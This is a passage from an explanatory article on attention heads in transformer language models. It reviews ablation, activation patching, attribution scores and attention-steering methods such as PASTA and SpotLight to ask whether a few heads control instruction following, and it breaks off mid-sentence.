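# Attention heads and instruction following: does a small subset of heads control what a language model does?

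## What is an attention head, and what would it mean for one to control behaviour?

An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of heads, and several lines of research report that a small share of them accounts for the model's ability to follow instructions and use the material in its prompt. If that is right, someone could change how a model responds by altering only a few dozen heads. To judge the claim, readers need to know what a head computes and which of at least four meanings of "control" is intended.

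### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In the smallest of the Meta models described in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), each vector has 4,096 numbers.

These vectors start the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers read from and write to. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

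Feed-forward blocks process each position separately, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can reach the answer at the end only through attention heads. Some heads must therefore carry information about the instruction, but it is an open question whether a few heads carry most of it.

### What one head computes

At each position a head multiplies the residual stream vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A good match means a large attention weight, and the weight sets how much of the value at that position the head takes up. In the standard formula, for current position *i* and source position *j*:

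$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value, *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key, and *W<sub>O</sub>* is a fourth learned matrix that maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the weights *A* lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

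In this example, a head with keys of length 4 processes the three tokens "French", ":" and "cat" in a prompt that asks for a translation. At "cat" the query is (2, 1, 0, 1). The keys are (2, 0, 1, 0) for "French", (0, 0, 1, 0) for the colon and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "cat". Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding the products gives scores of 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1, and softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, so "French" gets about two thirds of the weight.

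Now let the values, shortened to two numbers each, be (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4). The weighted sum is (2.66, 1.16). If *W<sub>O</sub>* leaves these numbers as they are, and the residual stream at "cat" held (1, 1) in those two places, it afterwards holds (3.66, 2.16). Later layers can now read at "cat" that the text concerns French. (The example leaves out the rescaling of each layer's input and the way the model encodes word order.)

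A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while its values and output matrix determine what content it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two steps are separable. The heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, so an experimenter can switch one off without changing the others in that layer. Later layers may still change, because they read from the stream after the head's output has been removed.

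### How many heads, and which parts they share

The smallest LLaMA model, usually called the 7-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all, so one per cent is about ten heads. Larger models have more. The largest model from Touvron and colleagues has 80 layers of 64 heads (5,120), and the largest in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 126 layers of 128 heads (16,128).

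In many newer models, the heads are less separate than these counts suggest. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, in which each head keeps its own query but a group of heads shares one set of keys and values. They wanted to speed up text generation, because a model has to reload all its stored keys and values for every token it writes. In their test on a large T5 model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score went from 47.2 to 47.1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seven heads share each set (*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, 2025).

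Sharing makes it less clear what counts as one head. Each query head still has its own attention weights and output, but changing a shared value affects the whole group unless the experimenter makes a separate copy for one head. *Weight Patching* (2026), which edits the parameters of single heads, notes that slicing out one head is more direct in Llama-2-13B, where heads share nothing, than in the later Llama models.

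### Where one can act on a head

An experimenter can intervene at three places in the formula. One is the attention weights, which attention steering changes. In the example above, raising the weight on "French" to 0.9 and shrinking the other two in proportion changes the head's result from (2.66, 1.16) to (3.60, 0.35). The head still moves the same kinds of content, but in a different mixture.

Changing the values alters what the head moves and leaves its choice of positions alone. Doubling the value at "French" gives (5.32, 1.16).

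The experimenter can also overwrite the head's output. The simplest form of ablation sets the output to zero, which leaves the residual stream at "cat" at (1, 1). Activation patching replaces the output with the one that the same head produced on a different prompt. Overwriting can add any vector to the stream, including vectors the head would never produce on real text, whereas reweighting can only mix values already present in the prompt. In that respect, a success with reweighting is closer to something the model might do unaided.

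### Four meanings of control

The weakest reading of "this head controls the behaviour" is that changing the head changes the behaviour. A steering experiment shows this, but it leaves open how the model produces the behaviour when nobody interferes. Every later layer reads the residual stream, so a vector written at one head can change the answer even if the model normally produces that answer in another way. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call what such experiments find a "control handle" and argue that calling it the mechanism needs further evidence. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

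*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) pointed out that a successful edit does not by itself show that the edited component is necessary for the behaviour or the best place to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) supported this point experimentally. They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that optimal edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the whole model for the behaviour.

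Two stronger claims are that a head is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that removing the head removes the behaviour, and that it is sufficient, meaning that supplying the head's output produces the behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) match each claim to a direction of patching between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Copying a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run tests necessity, and copying its output from the clean run into the corrupted run tests sufficiency.

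A head can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a circuit needs heads A and B together. Removing A destroys the answer, but supplying only A's correct output to a corrupted run doesn't restore it, because B's output is still wrong. If instead either head is enough, supplying A's output restores the answer, but removing A does no harm because B still produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda connect this second case with "backup heads", which take over a task when an experimenter disables the heads that normally perform it.

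Joshi and colleagues apply a stricter standard for calling a head necessary. They argue that an average drop over many prompts does not show that the answer to a particular prompt would have failed without the head. In their view, that stronger claim requires a model of what stays fixed when the head is removed. Anyone can rerun the same prompt with the head switched off, so the practical difficulty is mostly in deciding what to hold fixed and what to put in the head's place.

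Whether a set of heads is sufficient also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) studied decisions in a model with 1,600 heads and first tried keeping a few top-ranked heads while replacing all the others with their averages. This disrupts the stream that the chosen heads depend on, so the paper then used a "knock-in" test, which holds everything outside the set at its values from the corrupted run and supplies only the chosen heads. Forty heads then recovered 0.86 of the decision, and removing the same number flipped it. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) studied models that take both images and text. Removal tests identified a small set of heads, but the performance of a standalone circuit stayed at zero until it contained nearly every head. Part of the difference probably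 comes from the test, since few heads would count as sufficient if they had to work without the rest of the model.

The fourth meaning is selectivity, where the head matters for this behaviour and little else. A head whose removal ruins arithmetic, grammar and recall alike is necessary for arithmetic, but it would be odd to say it controls arithmetic in particular. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, measures selectivity as the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task tested. Across three models and six kinds of prompt, sets of five heads were cleanly selective in 13 of 18 cases. For clock arithmetic in a Qwen model, removing the selected five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest damage to any other task tested was 0.486, a division by about 1.6.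 The score depends on the comparison tasks, so a head can look selective because nobody tested another task that depends on it.

Even selective heads can have an unclear role. Quirke copied the state of the leading clock head from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt to see whether the model would start adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control patch that did not change the operation raised it by 1.338. The head mattered for clock arithmetic, but it did not carry an instruction to add that could be transferred between prompts.

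### What counts as following an instruction, or using context

A claim that a head controls behaviour needs to specify the behaviour. Studies usually measure instruction following by whether the output complies with the instruction span of the prompt. They report either the share of answers that meet a checkable requirement, such as a format or length, or the accuracy on a task that the prompt describes in words. A prompt can also show worked examples instead of describing the task. Touvron and colleagues tested their models both ways, and on one set of factual questions the 7-billion-parameter model went from 16.8 per cent correct with no examples to 26.1 per cent with 64. A head that helps a model use examples may not help it follow instructions.

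Context use is broader than instruction following. One common measure is accuracy on questions whose answers are in the prompt. Another, from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), compares how well a model predicts late and early tokens in a text. It is the loss (the negative log-probability of the token that comes next) at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. A result of −0.4 would mean that the extra context makes the right token about one and a half times as probable. The measure covers all uses of context, including plain repetition, so a head can improve it without playing any part in following instructions.

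### The first results

Researchers at first read attention weights as showing what a model relied on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how this became less common after experiments in 2019 showed that very different attention weights could yield the same prediction. Removing a head was a more direct way to test whether the model relied on it.

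Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from an English–French translation model. Only eight of the 96 heads in the part that reads the source sentence changed translation quality significantly when removed, and removing four of those eight improved it. When they removed many heads together, quality fell sharply only after about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads were gone, or about 40 per cent in BERT, an early language model for classifying text. Kadem and Zheng write in their review that this study found 70 to 90 per cent of BERT's heads removable, well above what Michel and colleagues reported.

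Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) went much further in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruning 38 of 48 heads from the encoder of an English–Russian translation model with a loss of 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score out of 100 for translation quality. The heads that survived longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. But the encoder kept training during the pruning, so the remaining heads could take over work from those removed. The result therefore shows how few heads a model can learn to manage with, not how few it used before pruning. Neither study involved a model that followed instructions.

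Work on induction heads linked attention heads to the use of context. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer models in December 2021, and Olsson and colleagues described them more fully in March 2022. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. When "Mrs" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Mrs Okonkwo", the head attends to "Okonkwo" and raises its score as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which has marked each token with the identity of the one before it. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random text, attends to tokens that came after earlier copies of the current token and makes the attended token more likely.

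Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of the use of context in large models too. In the 34 transformers they followed through training, induction heads formed during the same short early period in which the models abruptly got better at using context. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced that ability. They rated their evidence for large models as medium and mainly correlational.

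## How do researchers find the heads that matter?

Olsson and colleagues could search for induction heads because they knew which attention pattern to look for. Researchers usually don't know beforehand what the heads behind a behaviour do, so they score every head in the model and keep the highest-scoring ones. The common scores measure different things, so a head that ranks high on one may rank low on another.

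### Removing one head at a time

The simplest score is the damage from ablation. For a prompt *x* with right answer *y*, an experimenter replaces the head's output *a<sub>h</sub>* with some neutral vector *r* and records how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

$$\mathrm{damage}(h) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x,\ a_h := r)$$

A score of 0.69 means that removing the head halves the probability of the right answer. Researchers average the score over many prompts and repeat the procedure for every head.

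A high score shows that the answer depends on the head's output, but it doesn't show what the head contributes. The score also depends on the replacement, *r*. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a dataset. Mean ablation keeps whatever the head writes on every prompt and removes only what varies. A head that always writes much the same vector can therefore score high under zero ablation and close to zero under mean ablation.

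### Activation patching and the indirect effect

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked out a version of activation patching that later studies have taken over. Their prompts showed a task through examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They also made corrupted prompts, in which they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed any task. For each head they computed the average output over the intact prompts for a task *t*. They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt *x̃*, put that average in place of the head's own output, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

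$$\mathrm{IE}(h \mid \tilde{x}) = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

This is the head's indirect effect on one prompt. Researchers average it over the corrupted prompts of each task, and then over tasks, to get the average indirect effect.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. The intact prompt is "hot → cold, big → small, wet → dry, tall →", and the right answer is "short". On three intact prompts like this one, the head's outputs, shortened to two numbers, are (2, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2), so its average is (3, 1). The corrupted prompt is "hot → dry, big → cold, wet → small, tall →". On this prompt the head writes (0, 1), and the model gives "short" a probability of 0.08. The experimenter reruns the corrupted prompt with (3, 1) in place of (0, 1) and lets all later layers recompute. The probability of "short" rises to 0.20, an indirect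 effect of 0.12. Two more corrupted prompts give smaller effects:

| Last word of the corrupted prompt | Right answer | Probability before | Probability after | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tall | short | 0.08 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| early | late | 0.15 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| rich | poor | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Average | | | | +0.04 |

If the same head averages 0.02 on a translation task, its average indirect effect over the two tasks is 0.03. The average doesn't show that most of the gain came from one prompt.

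A high indirect effect shows that supplying the head's usual output moves the model towards the right answer on a corrupted prompt, but not that the model needs the head on an intact one. The score also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt, because a head that produces the same output on both versions scores zero, however much the answer relies on it.

Todd and colleagues measured the probability of a single token, which doesn't suit behaviours that are spread over a whole response, such as refusing a request or writing in verse. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, therefore scored entire responses. They ran a model on a request for prose and patched in one head's output from a request for verse. The head's score was the log-probability of the model's verse response minus that of its original prose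 response. They did not subtract the score without the patch, but doing so would not change the ranking because that score is the same for every head.

The choice between probabilities and their logarithms can change the ranking of heads. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is larger than a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 in probability (0.10 against 0.04), but smaller in log-probability (0.18 against 1.61). *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses log-probabilities rather than the raw scores that go into the softmax, because the scale of raw scores can vary a lot between conditions.

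### How many heads to keep

After ranking the heads, researchers still have to choose how many to keep. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and raised the number roughly in proportion for larger models, to 20 of 1,024 in the smallest Llama 2 and 100 of 5,120 in the largest. They chose this share of about 2 per cent themselves, so it is not evidence that 2 per cent of heads matter.

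The spread of the scores is better evidence. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, computed average indirect effects in Llama and Qwen models and found that most heads scored close to zero and a few scored high. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports the same pattern from patching one head at a time in Gemma-4-26B, a model that takes images and text, on a task of matching by relation. But the three strongest heads mattered only for direct answers. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy to chance when it answered directly, yet it scored 100 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first.

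With a thousand heads, some will score well by luck. *Emergent Structured Representations* repeatedly flipped the signs of the measured effects at random to estimate how large an effect could arise by chance, then kept only the heads with larger effects.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching heads one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the indirect effects together, by multiplying the change in each head's output by the gradient, which is the rate at which the result responds to small changes in that output:

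$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(h) = \nabla_{a_h} \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}) \cdot \left(\bar{a}_h^{\,t} - a_h(\tilde{x})\right)$$

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues apply the same idea to whole responses, though they write the subtraction in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. In the invented example, the patch changes the head's output by (3, 0). If the gradient at (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.10), the estimated rise in log-probability is 0.75. The true rise is 0.92, because the probability goes from 0.08 to 0.20.

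The estimate assumes that the model's response changes linearly with the patch, so it can be wrong when the patch is large or the response levels off. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that it correlates strongly with the real indirect effect in many cases, though less so in the first and last layers. Averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the intact run reduces this error but takes more computation. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, did this with 20 points to score individual weights. Zeroing the 10,000 top-ranked weights hurt the model more than zeroing random ones in 16 of 18 cases. In the other two, it improved the model's predictions, possibly because they had ranked the weights by the absolute value of their scores, which puts helpful and harmful weights in the same list.

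### Direct logit attribution, split by prompt span

A logit is a token's score before the model turns the scores into probabilities. The model computes the logits by applying a linear map to the residual stream, after a rescaling step that this method has to hold fixed or ignore. Each token's logit is therefore a sum that includes one term from each head.

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it reads from, so an analyst can divide the head's term by parts of the prompt. For a span *S*, such as the instruction span, the share is

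$$D_S(h) = u_y \cdot W_O \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where *u<sub>y</sub>* is the vector that the model uses to score token *y*, and the other symbols are those of the attention formula. The earlier example had a head that read "French", a colon and "cat". With its attention weights and values, the three tokens contribute (2.66, 0), (0, 0.18) and (0, 0.98). If *u<sub>y</sub>* for the French word "chat" is (0.5, 0.2), their shares of the logit are 1.33, 0.04 and 0.20. About 85 per cent of what this head adds directly to "chat" comes from the token "French".

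The method needs only one ordinary run per prompt. A high score shows that the head's output, read directly, favours the answer. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), who used the same projection on a classifier that detects malicious prompts, point out that reading the outputs of middle layers as if they were final can mislead, because those layers do not represent information in quite the same form as the last layer.

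### Linear probes on head outputs

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on a model's internal values. To rank heads, the experimenter collects texts with and without some property, such as a true or a false answer, and records every head's output at the last token. Each head then gets its own classifier:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(w_h \cdot a_h + b_h)$$

Here *σ* converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets *w<sub>h</sub>* and *b<sub>h</sub>*. The head's score is the share of held-out texts that its classifier gets right. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who used this method for comparison, trained on four fifths of the texts and scored on the remaining fifth. A high score shows that a simple rule can recover the property from the head's output. The experimenter never changes the model, so the score is no evidence that the model uses the property.

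### Attention mass

The cheapest scores use attention weights alone. Attention mass is the total weight that a head gives to a span, usually from the last token of the prompt:

$$M_S(h) = \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}$$

Some scores are designed for a particular question. The retrieval score, for instance, counts how often a head attends most strongly to the token that the model has to find. Another score in the survey by Zheng and colleagues identifies heads biased towards "no" by comparing their attention to the words "Yes" and "No" in the prompt.

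A head can have high mass on the instruction because it is tracking the instruction, or because it attends there whatever the prompt asks. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) separated these cases in models that listen to recordings of six speakers and describe what one of them said. It defined a second score, selectivity, as the attention on the segment the question is about divided by the attention on all six segments. In a made-up example with two segments, a head that always gives 0.40 to each has a mass of 0.40 but a selectivity of only 0.5. A head that gives 0.09 to whichever segment the question is about and 0.01 to the other has a mass of 0.09 and a selectivity of 0.9.

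Neither score accounts for the values. A head can attend strongly to a position and move almost nothing from it. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore compared scores based on attention weights with the average length of a head's output vector. Experimenters can zero heads with short output vectors and lose little or no accuracy.

### What the scores cost

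The table shows the computation needed for a model with 1,024 heads and 100 prompts. A forward pass is one run of the model, and a backward pass is the extra computation that gives the gradients.

| Score | Passes through the model | What else it needs | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 102,500 forward | A replacement value | The answer depends on the head's output |
| Activation patching | 102,600 forward | Intact and corrupted prompts | The head's usual output pushes towards the answer |
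| Attribution patching | 200 forward, 100 backward | Intact and corrupted prompts | The same, if the straight-line estimate holds |
| Direct logit attribution | 100 forward | The answer token | The head writes directly in favour of the answer |
| Linear probe | 100 forward | Labels, and 1,024 small classifiers | Its output contains the property |
| Attention mass | 100 forward | A marked span | The head reads from the span |

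Researchers can also score heads by how well they serve the intended use. PASTA, an attention steering method, steers one head at a time and ranks the heads by how much this improves performance on a task.

### Why the rankings differ

A probe can score well on a head that has no influence on the answer. *COMPASS* (2026), which looks for heads that carry a signal of whether an answer is correct, notes that such a property can be read from several heads, although only a small subset of them changes the output when an experimenter intervenes on them. This is expected, because once one head has written information to the residual stream, any later head can copy it, and a probe on the later head will succeed even if nothing downstream uses the copy.

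Opiełka and colleagues found a similar split without training any probes. They scored each head by whether its outputs were alike for prompts that showed the same concept, such as antonyms, in different languages or formats. Most of the heads that scored highest did not have high indirect effects. Patching from one format into another still picked out the original high-effect heads, even though this method might have favoured the top-scoring ones.

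Direct logit attribution misses heads that work through other heads. Induction heads, for example, need information from a head in an earlier layer to find their target, but that information does not itself favour the answer, so the earlier head's direct score could be zero. The method can also overrate a head, because later layers may cancel what the head writes. Bouger and colleagues removed the six heads whose direct projections were strongest on harmless prompts that the classifier had correctly passed. The classifier then missed 273 more attacks but correctly passed 47 more harmless prompts. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.015, and they suggest that other heads compensated.

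Compensation is a problem for every test that changes one head at a time. If a head has a backup, ablating it alone gives it a score near zero. Testing all pairs is rarely practical, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) instead learns a soft gate for every head, using ordinary next-token prediction on any dataset, and sorts the heads into those that help, those that interfere and those that make no difference. Fitting the gates together should catch some combinations that single-head tests miss, but if two heads are interchangeable, the fit could keep either one.

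### How far the rankings agree

Three of these studies counted how many heads two rankings had in common. The chance figures are based on random draws from all heads in the model. Sheng and Fu reported their own chance figures, and the others follow from the number of heads.

| Rankings compared | Model | Heads in common | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass and selectivity (Das) | Qwen2-Audio | 69 of 100 | 9.8 |
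| | SALMONN | 37 of 100 | 6.3 |
| | Ultravox | 4 of 100 | 9.8 |
| Indirect effect and concept similarity (Opiełka and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 100 | 9.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 6 of 100 | 2.0 |
| Routing score and mean ablation (Sheng and Fu) | Dense | 31 of 90 | 8.8 |
| | 75% sparse | 46 of 90 | 8.8 |
| Routing score and patching (Sheng and Fu) | Dense | 32 of 90 | 8.8 |
| | 75% sparse | 39 of 90 | 8.8 |

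Das's two scores come from the same attention weights, but they disagree almost completely in Ultravox. When Das steered the attention of the hundred most selective heads towards a chosen speaker, Ultravox described that speaker on 99.0 per cent of trials. Steering the hundred heads with the highest mass achieved this on only 1.7 per cent. The two sets lie about seventeen layers apart, so depth may explain part of the difference. In the other five settings that Das tested, the mass-ranked heads did better than random ones. A fresh set of recordings gave 94 of the same top hundred heads in Ultravox, so unreliable measurement does not explain the disagreement there.

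Sheng and Fu compared a score based on connections with direct interventions. They trained small transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step in short logical proofs. One was dense (its weights were unrestricted), and one had 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. For each of nine tasks they extracted a circuit, a set of components that preserves the prediction when the rest are ablated. A head's routing score is the number of connections in the circuit that pass through it. They took the ten heads with the highest routing scores on each task and checked how many were among the hundred whose ablation or patching changed the model's loss most.

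The overlap was between three and a half and five times the chance level, so the routing score carries information about which heads matter. But in the dense model about two thirds of the selected heads fell outside the top hundred, even though that is a generous target for a list of ten. The chance level is probably also too low, because the selected heads sit mostly in particular layers, and a matched control drawn from the same layers might also have scored above 8.8.

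Many heads had equal routing scores, and Sheng and Fu's standard rule broke ties by the order in which the heads are numbered. This numbering produced almost all the apparent similarity between the dense and sparse models' top ten heads. Under the standard rule, the overlap (heads on both lists divided by heads on either list) was 0.666, or about eight heads in ten. When they broke ties at random, it fell to 0.028, or about half a head in ten. When they ranked heads by measured intervention effects, it was 0.00585, which works out to one shared head in one of the nine tasks and none in the others.

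Researchers can compare rankings by steering the heads each one selects. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried this on several models and conclude that patching consistently beats probes when steering only a few heads, but patching does not always lead in their averages over all settings. In Qwen-14B, they tried to turn prose into verse by overwriting the selected heads with their average output on verse prompts. The success rate was 0.45 for heads chosen by probes, 0.20 for patching and 0.08 for ablation. When they instead added the difference between the average verse and prose outputs, the rate was 0.36 for ablation, 0.28 for patching and 0.17 for probes, with probes doing no better than random selection. The model and task were the same in both tests, so the best selection method depended on how the researchers steered the heads.

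## Does redirecting the attention of a few heads make models follow instructions?

The claim that a few dozen heads are enough to make a model follow instructions comes from PASTA, an attention steering method that Zhang, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023). They designed it to let users mark part of a prompt so that it counts for more, much like putting it in bold type. PASTA produced large gains on two early models. Two later methods, SpotLight and InstABoost, steer every head and reportedly outperform PASTA, so the heads it selected may not have been special.

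### How PASTA steers and selects

In each selected head, PASTA multiplies every attention weight outside the instruction span *S* by a small number *α*. It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1 again:

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \in S \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin S} A_{ij}$$

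Zhang and colleagues set *α* to 0.01. They shrank the other weights to a hundredth rather than multiplying the instruction's weights by 100, which has the same effect, because shrinking can be numerically more stable. The weights inside the instruction keep their relative sizes, so a head that attends mostly to the word "JSON" in the instruction still does so. Zhang and colleagues warn against setting *α* to zero, which would stop the steered heads from attending to the rest of the prompt.

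To choose the heads, they took 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, steered one head at a time and measured performance. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so this takes about 4.1 million runs, although 200 examples gave nearly the same result on one task. They then ranked the heads for each task, kept those in the top *k* on all four, and steered these together.

The cut-off was loose. A head in LLaMA-7B had to rank in the top 300, 400 or 500 on every task, which left 25, 53 or 86 heads. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 8, 24 or 58 heads would still have passed. Some heads therefore do seem to help across tasks, but many of the 86 may have passed by chance. For JSON formatting in GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues kept heads in the top 350 of 448, which excludes only about the worst fifth on each task. That left 153 heads, about a third of the model's heads, which is hard to call a small set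 of special heads when unrelated rankings would have left about 167.

### What PASTA achieved

Two of the four tasks test instruction following. Both start with a short biography and end with an instruction, which PASTA emphasises. In JSON formatting, the model must give the person's occupation in JSON, a standard data format. One score is the share of outputs that are valid JSON, and a second is the share that also contain the right occupation. In pronoun changing, the model must rewrite the biography with "they" in place of "she" and "he".

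The table gives percentages on 5,000 test examples per task. "Other tasks" means the researchers chose the heads without using the task they were testing, and "all tasks" means they included it.

| Model | Method | Valid JSON | Valid JSON with the right answer | Pronouns changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Prompt alone | 60.0 | 54.9 | 71.8 |
| | Prompt with three examples | 84.9 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
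| | PASTA, heads from other tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 | 83.7 |
| | PASTA, heads from all tasks | 96.6 | 85.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-J | Prompt alone | 28.8 | 25.1 | 39.9 |
| | Prompt with three examples | 84.2 | 72.7 | 35.8 |
| | PASTA, heads from other tasks | 46.7 | 34.7 | 91.6 |
| | PASTA, heads from all tasks | 91.5 | 18.6 | 93.0 |

Marking the instruction in the prompt did not work. Putting asterisks around it cut the share of LLaMA-7B's outputs that were valid JSON from 60.0 to 18.6 per cent. PASTA also helped on the other two tasks, which test the use of facts in the prompt. The headline gain for LLaMA-7B, 22 percentage points over a prompt with three examples, is an average over all four tasks, with heads chosen using all four. When the researchers chose heads without using the tested task, the gain was 12 points, which is a fairer estimate for a user with a new instruction and no labelled examples.

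### Better format, worse answers

In two rows of the table, PASTA produced more valid JSON but fewer right answers than the prompt alone. With GPT-J, valid JSON rose from 28.8 to 91.5 per cent of outputs, while right answers fell from 25.1 to 18.6 per cent. The share of valid JSON outputs that named the right occupation fell from 87 to 20 per cent. In LLaMA-7B with heads from other tasks, this share fell from 92 to 56 per cent.

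The likely reason is that the instruction states the format while the biography contains the answer. A head that gives nearly all its attention to the instruction has little left for the biography. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they redirected more heads. Compliance improved, but after some point the answers got worse and the text became more repetitive. They got the best results on LLaMA-7B with 50 to 100 heads, or 5 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, and recommend 50 to 150 in general.

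The loss of right answers depended on which heads were steered. Steering the heads that ranked highest for JSON formatting alone gave GPT-J 85.7 per cent valid JSON and 79.4 per cent right answers. Steering the 153 heads shared across tasks gave slightly more valid JSON but fewer right answers. Averaged over all four tasks, GPT-J scored 93.3 with task-specific heads, 88.2 with every head that ranked highly on any task, and 85.2 with the shared heads. LLaMA-7B also scored highest with task-specific heads, at 96.6, but it did better with the shared heads (95.5) than with every head that ranked highly on any task (92.2).

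A similar pattern appeared in Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. Redirecting the shared heads from LLaMA-7B barely changed Vicuna's rate of valid JSON (65.4 to 66.1 per cent) and lowered its correct answers from 61.8 to 56.0 per cent. Using LLaMA-7B's JSON-specific heads instead raised correct answers to 86.5 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection on Vicuna with 200 examples, correct answers reached 94.6 per cent. They concluded that heads did not need to be selected again after such training, but on this task doing so raised correct answers by another eight points.

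### Few heads against all heads

Most of the evidence that selection matters comes from a comparison on JSON formatting in LLaMA-7B. Steering all 1,024 heads scored worse than no steering, while steering only the selected heads scored much better. The effects of steering single heads or whole layers varied widely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering every head amplifies the instruction at the expense of other information the model needs, and disrupts heads that have unrelated functions.

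If the problem is over-emphasis, steering any 53 heads might avoid it, whereas the choice of heads matters if the problem is disturbing the wrong ones. A control that steered 53 random heads from the same layers would help separate these explanations, but the comparison covered only selected heads, single heads, whole layers and the full model.

### SpotLight sets a minimum share in every head

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, dropped the selection step. Their method, SpotLight, checks what share *ψ<sub>i</sub>* of its attention a head gives to the instruction span from position *i*. If the share is below a target, SpotLight adds a constant to the scores of the instruction tokens before the softmax:

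$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_i} \quad \text{for } j \in S, \text{ if } \psi_i < \psi_{\text{target}}$$

Here *s* is the score that goes into the softmax. Adding log 2 to a score doubles that token's weight before rescaling, so the rule doubles the instruction weights of a head at half the target. It leaves heads at or above the target unchanged. The rule applies in every head and layer. The target was 10 per cent in the main experiments. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) published the same formula and main results at a computational linguistics conference the following March.

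The rescaling leaves the head slightly short of its target, at a new share of

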